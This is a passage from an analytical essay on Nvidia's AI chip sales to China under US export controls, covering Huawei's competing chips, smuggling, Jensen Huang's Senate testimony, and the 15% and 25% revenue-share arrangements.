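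The third premise is easier to defend as a claim about what the aim should be. If Chinese developers write their software for American chips, Nvidia keeps its customers and the US government can still threaten to withhold the chips. Nvidia may also learn from those developers. According to the Phoenix article, the investor Kai-Fu Lee recalled on a podcast that Huang had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers about a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. But Washington would have to weigh this benefit to Nvidia against the extra computing power that China would gain from the sales.

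### How much computing power China has

If the aim was to limit China's computing power, the relevant evidence is how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He expected most or all of them to go to Chinese companies, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Kessler ran the controls and had an interest in showing that they worked, but he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

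Kessler's estimate was probably too low. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. The 910C was Huawei's newest chip in April 2025, so most of the 910C sales probably fell within the following year. Kessler was estimating production capacity and Epoch was estimating sales, which can include chips or parts made earlier, but the difference is large and favours Huang's case.

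The H20 was also not far ahead of what Huawei could offer. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C at 0.76 of an H100, while the H20 has only 0.15 of an H100's total processing performance. In raw arithmetic, one 910C therefore replaces about five H20s, and even 200,000 910Cs could match a million H20s. This comparison leaves out memory speed, which was the H20's main strength.

Compared with the United States, however, China remains a long way behind:

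| Comparison | Huawei | Nvidia or the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | 1.5 million | Nvidia: about 6 million | 4 times |
| Computing power made in 2026 (Somala and Bye) | – | Nvidia | about 25 times |
| Computing power of the Horinger and Colossus 2 data centres, in H100s (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 times |

The second gap is much wider than the first because Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the processing speed of Nvidia's B300. Feith (2026), who testified before the Senate Banking Committee in June, cited a still wider gap. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. The institute campaigns for tighter controls, and Epoch's figures show a smaller gap, but both sets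 of estimates put Huawei well behind.

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Their estimates range from computing power equivalent to 36,000 H100s to 141,000. At the top of that range, Horinger would have about 12% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison shows how far China is from matching the largest American clusters, which matter most for training. It does not measure national totals, and the article names two other Chinese sites that may be slightly larger.

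The best evidence for Huang concerns whole systems and inference. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as good as Nvidia's NVL72. Huawei's system has 384 chips and Nvidia's has 72, so Huawei was using more than five chips for every one of Nvidia's. By Epoch's ratings, 384 of Huawei's 910Cs equal 292 H100s and 72 of Nvidia's B200s equal 180, so it is credible that Huawei can match an Nvidia system if it has enough chips.

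DeepSeek then showed that Huawei's chips could run a popular model for real customers. On 1 December 2026 it released the software that runs its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the model typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and wrote about 138 tokens per second for each user. It started so quickly partly because most of the input was cached, which let DeepSeek reuse earlier calculations. The figures cover inference, so they do not show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model. But inference was what the H20 did best, and DeepSeek was doing it at scale without Nvidia's chips.

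Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, called Huawei's software and hardware "already mature" and expected DeepSeek to depend mainly on them by 2027 or 2028. They also wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

That shortage is the main problem with Huang's argument. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, banning the H20 removes those chips from China's supply without immediately adding any from Huawei. Over several years the effect could reverse, because Huawei gains revenue and developers improve its software, as DeepSeek has done. Huang was therefore largely right that the controls helped Chinese competitors, but wrong to conclude by May 2025 that they had failed, because they were still keeping China's computing power well below what it wanted to buy.

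### "No evidence" of diversion

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reported an interview Huang gave in Taipei on 17 May 2025, four days before his Computex remarks. Fortune quoted him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's newest product at the time, weighed nearly two tons, and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

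The system's weight was a weak argument because Nvidia's chips also go into much smaller servers. Nvidia had used a similar argument against Anthropic a few weeks earlier, and it was weak then too.

US prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to smuggle to China about $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers, which contain Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix*, the alleged route ran through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Huang responded that Nvidia insists on its partners' compliance and said he hoped Super Micro would improve. If the charges are true, the servers were worth about as much as the H20s Nvidia could not ship in the spring of 2025.

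Smuggling also weakens the case Huang made at Computex, because buyers would not pay smugglers for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's servers if the "second best" were good enough. The smuggling does support a different criticism, that the government enforced the controls badly, but Huang could hardly make that criticism while denying that diversion took place.

### The Senate hearing of December 2026

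Huang changed his position on smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told its Republican chairman, Tim Scott. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China. Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips are diverted along the way.

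Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government is investigating for diversion. Huang testified that he had learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

These dates make Huang's May 2025 statement hard to defend. When he said there was no evidence of any diversion, he knew that the government suspected a customer, Megaspeed, and Nvidia cut Megaspeed off within weeks. An investigation does not prove diversion, however, and Huang may have thought Megaspeed was innocent.

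Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying. She said he had sworn there was no evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news, according to the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). She said he had also claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, though some were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Warren also accused him of dismissing the risk that China's military would get Nvidia's chips while the company sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. Those sales did not necessarily break the rules, because Nvidia had been free to sell the H20 there until April 2025.

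Huang replied, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He was more careful in his written testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), where he wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. That could be true even if several customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia had not believed they were. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told him she could not tell whether he was showing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence".

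Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang answered that those users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. The difficulty he described is real, and it is the reason governments put controls on third countries. Nvidia had said in January 2025 that such controls would do nothing for security.

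Huang now accepted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. Nvidia had appointed a chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps locate its chips. He conceded that some customers and countries might refuse to use it.

Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang still wanted to sell older generations of chips to China where the government allowed it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Several senators were unconvinced and called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify.

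## The July 2025 reversal and the 15% revenue share

Three months after it stopped sales of the H20, the Trump administration promised to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. In August President Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under the new licences, though it had once expected to sell about $8 billion worth in a single quarter.

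### From a promise to the first licences

Huang met Trump in Washington in July 2025 and also visited Beijing that month. On 14 July Nvidia said it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had "assured" it of licences. Huang was less precise with reporters in Beijing. He said the government had "approved for us filing licenses", according to Fortune (2025), and Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that he told Phoenix TV the United States had lifted its restrictions on the chip. But the April licence requirement was still in force. Companies don't need approval to apply for a licence, and the government had promised only that it would grant the ones Nvidia applied for.

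Officials began reviewing the H20 licence applications in late July, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department started issuing the licences on Friday 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again.

In their 10 August article, they also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Nvidia had agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China to secure the licences. Trump confirmed the figure the next day. According to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), he told a press conference that he had first wanted 20% and that Huang had negotiated him down.

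| Date in 2025 | Event | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Government promises Nvidia H20 licences | Nvidia, in a public statement |
| Late July | Officials start reviewing applications | Nvidia, on its earnings call |
| 8 August | Commerce starts issuing licences | Press report; Nvidia's filing confirms the month |
| 10 August | Nvidia agrees to a 15% revenue share | An unnamed person, in a press report |
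| 11 August | The government will take 15% | Trump, on the record |
| 27 August | Officials "expect" 15%, but no regulation exists | Nvidia, on its earnings call and in its filing |

The unnamed person and Trump both described a settled deal, but Nvidia wrote in its filings only that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money. Companies word their filings carefully because shareholders can sue over them. Nvidia probably did not think it owed anything until the government published a rule.

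Huang's lobbying had a more visible effect here than on the diffusion rule, since Trump credited him with the lower revenue share. It is less clear that Huang persuaded the administration to reopen sales. The meetings are consistent with that, but the Commerce Secretary gave a different explanation.

### The administration's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July that the renewed H20 sales were connected to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. The administration had stopped H20 sales to China in April on the grounds that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By July, the trade negotiations had progressed, though the chip itself had not changed.

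Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, objected to this. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips," he said, and he called the revenue arrangement a dangerous misuse of them. Magnets have military uses, so a government could reasonably give up a minor security control to obtain them, but only if it first decided that the H20 was worth less to China's armed forces than the magnets were to America's. Neither Lutnick's reported remark nor Trump's contains that judgement.

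Lutnick also argued that selling China lower-grade chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Huang had made much the same case in May and repeated it in Nvidia's July statement, which called for "every civil model" to run best on American technology. Trump's explanation was that the H20 was "obsolete" and "essentially" an old chip.

These two arguments conflict, because an obsolete chip will not keep customers who can buy something better from Huawei. Trump was right that the H20 was slow at arithmetic but wrong about its usefulness for inference, where its fast memory gives it an edge over the H100. The administration must have known this, since in April it had made memory bandwidth one of the triggers for the licence requirement.

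Newsday quotes Huang in Beijing predicting that the H20 would be "very successful here" because its memory bandwidth suited the models of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. That was a good commercial argument, but it also supported the security objection to selling the chip. If the H20 suits China's leading models, selling it will let Chinese companies run those models for more users, and the same hardware can serve a military customer.

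### How the 15% would have worked

The revenue share applied to sales, not profit. On $1 billion of licensed H20 sales, the government would have received:

15% × $1,000 million = $150 million

Nvidia would have kept $850 million. If the chips had cost $400 million to make, the revenue share would have reduced Nvidia's gross profit from $600 million to $450 million, so the government would have taken a quarter of the profit. At a lower profit margin, it would have taken a larger fraction.

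Nvidia could have tried to charge its customers more. To keep the full $1 billion after paying the government, it would have had to raise its prices by nearly 18%:

$1,000 million ÷ 0.85 ≈ $1,176 million

That would have made Huawei's chips more attractive, and Nvidia later warned investors that it might not be able to pass on any of the cost.

Nvidia still had a good reason to accept the terms, since it would get most of the revenue from China instead of none. It had also already booked the $4.5 billion H20 charge. For chips whose full cost was already in the accounts, nearly all of the remaining $850 million would have counted as profit.

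Capital Brief reported Nvidia's estimate that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in October if geopolitical problems eased. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival, was to pay the same 15% on its MI308, an AI chip that the administration had also blocked in April. The shared rate suggests that officials had not based it on the risk each chip posed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025).

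Nvidia at first would not discuss the terms of the payment and told the press that it follows the rules the government sets. It also said America "cannot repeat 5G", a reference to the mobile networks in which Huawei had overtaken Western suppliers. The account of Huang's part in the bargaining comes from Trump.

Nvidia was franker with its shareholders at the end of August, warning that any request for a percentage of its revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay. In May Huang had complained that the United States was missing out on tax revenue from China, but he presumably did not mean a levy on Nvidia's sales.

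### The legal objections

The US Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, thought this was probably why the arrangement had no precedent. The administration could call the payment a fee, he said, but 15% of sales revenue was about as standard a tax as there is.

Supreme Court precedent supports him. The Court allows the government to charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it barred the government from collecting a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value on exports. The Court treated the charge as a tax because the amount depended on the cargo's value and not on how much the ship used the harbour. The H20 payment also depends on the value of the goods. Reviewing a licence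 for $1 billion of chips may take no more work than reviewing one for $10 million, but the government would collect $150 million on the first and $1.5 million on the second.

The administration could reply that it had not "laid" a tax, because Nvidia had agreed to pay. Trump's description of "a little deal" fits that defence. But Nvidia could not legally sell the chip without a licence, and a payment required to get one is hard to call voluntary. If consent were enough, the government could get around the ban on export taxes by requiring a licence for any product and then negotiating a price.

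A more promising reply is that the Constitution protects goods exported "from any State", but Nvidia's chips come from factories in Asia. The company also told investors that it warehouses a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. An H20 that travelled from Taiwan to Hong Kong to Shanghai would never have been in an American state, so a court might well decide that the clause does not cover it.

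That reply doesn't answer the other objection, which is statutory. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, wherever the chips are made. The administration could argue that the 15% was a charge on later sales and not on the application, but "in connection with" is broad, and Trump had said publicly that he wanted the money in exchange for the licences. The statutory objection therefore looks stronger than Scissors's constitutional point about export taxes, although it has attracted less attention.

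Nobody had a strong reason to take either objection to court. Nvidia was the obvious plaintiff, but it wanted more licences from the government it would have had to sue. Scissors did not expect the arrangement to last, and thought it was bad policy even if it was legal. He argued that relaxing a national security control to raise revenue has the same effect as cutting the defence budget.

Giving the government 15% of the revenue would not make the H20 safe to sell to China if it was too dangerous before. If it was already safe, the government had no security reason to block it in April. The share also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales, which is awkward because the government also has to decide whether to refuse them.

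### What Nvidia sold

The H20 licences produced almost no sales:

| Period | H20 sales to China | Other H20 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended 27 July 2025 | none | about $650 million, to one customer outside China |
| Licences granted in August, to the filing for the quarter ended 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | – |
| The same licences, to the annual report for the year ended 25 January 2026 | about $60 million in total | – |

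Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia's filing and the Financial Times both put them in August. In the filing, from late August, Nvidia told shareholders that it had not yet shipped anything under the licences. By November it had sold about $50 million of H20s, in a quarter when its total revenue was $57.0 billion. Those sales were at most 2.5% of what the company had thought possible in August.

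The final figure of about $60 million comes from Nvidia's annual report. A single customer outside China, which had never needed a licence, had bought more than ten times as much in one quarter, letting Nvidia reverse $180 million of the charge it had taken in the spring. Huang had hoped in July that renewed sales in China would recover some of the company's losses, but the clearest recovery came from this sale.

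The government did not write the 15% into a regulation during 2025. In its November filing, Nvidia again reported that officials expected a share of revenue but that no rule existed. Officials now expected "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed sales of Nvidia's products in general, while the August filing had mentioned only the H20. Nvidia did not report any payment in either filing's description of the arrangement. A 15% payment on $60 million would be only $9 million.

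### China's response to the H20

Part of the shortfall came from US policy, because the licences covered only certain H20 products and customers, and the rest came from Beijing. Chinese reactions to the July announcement were mixed, and by the end of August Nvidia was telling shareholders that the Chinese government had publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities.

The suspicion originated in the United States, where members of Congress had proposed requiring chipmakers to add certain features to their products. In its filing, Nvidia discusses the possibility that Washington would demand mechanisms for tracking chips or slowing them down remotely. Nvidia said that its chips, including the H20, had no such vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could put buyers off without proving otherwise, and Nvidia acknowledged that the questions were discouraging its customers.

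China's competition regulator added to the pressure on 15 September 2025. China had conditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, and the regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the conditions by offering Chinese customers weaker products than it sold elsewhere. US law required Nvidia to do that, so on this reading the company could not sell AI chips in China without breaking either Chinese or US rules.

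By November Nvidia was reporting that the Chinese government had taken more direct measures. It had encouraged companies to buy from domestic suppliers and restricted them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, including chips designed specifically for China. A Chinese agency had also endorsed standards for the computing performance of data-centre chips relative to power use and memory bandwidth.

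The H20 would do badly on the second of those measures. It can perform 296 trillion operations a second and read 4.0 trillion bytes a second, or 74 operations per byte, compared with about 590 for the H100. A Chinese minimum for this ratio could therefore rule out the H20 because of the same compromise that had satisfied the American limits.

In August Nvidia wrote that it "may be unable" to create a competitive chip for China that Washington would approve. In November it wrote that it could not deliver one that both Washington and Beijing would approve, and that it was effectively shut out of the market. It still put much of the blame on American export controls. That understates Beijing's role, because Nvidia held American licences it could not fully use.

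Beijing's behaviour also complicates the argument for selling the H20. Huang and Lutnick had assumed that Chinese developers would stay with American technology if Washington let them buy it. Many probably wanted to, since Nvidia had billions of dollars' worth of H20 orders before April, but their government also influenced what they bought. Huang could fairly answer that the April ban had shown Chinese officials how quickly the US could cut off supply, and that licences granted four months later could not reassure them. But China had been pursuing its own chips since at least 2019, and it might have restricted Nvidia whenever it judged that Huawei could supply enough.

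### The H200 licences and the November 2026 outlook

In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a larger cut of 25%. The government collects it as an import tariff, since the licences require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection before they go to China. The Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports, so this design is easier to defend than the 15% share. Nvidia has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers. By August 2026 it had shipped only a fraction of the H200s it was allowed to sell, because the Chinese government restricted purchases, and it had booked a $0.4 billion charge for the excess. In its forecast of 17 November 2026, reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter and assumes that none of it will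 come from data-centre computing in China.
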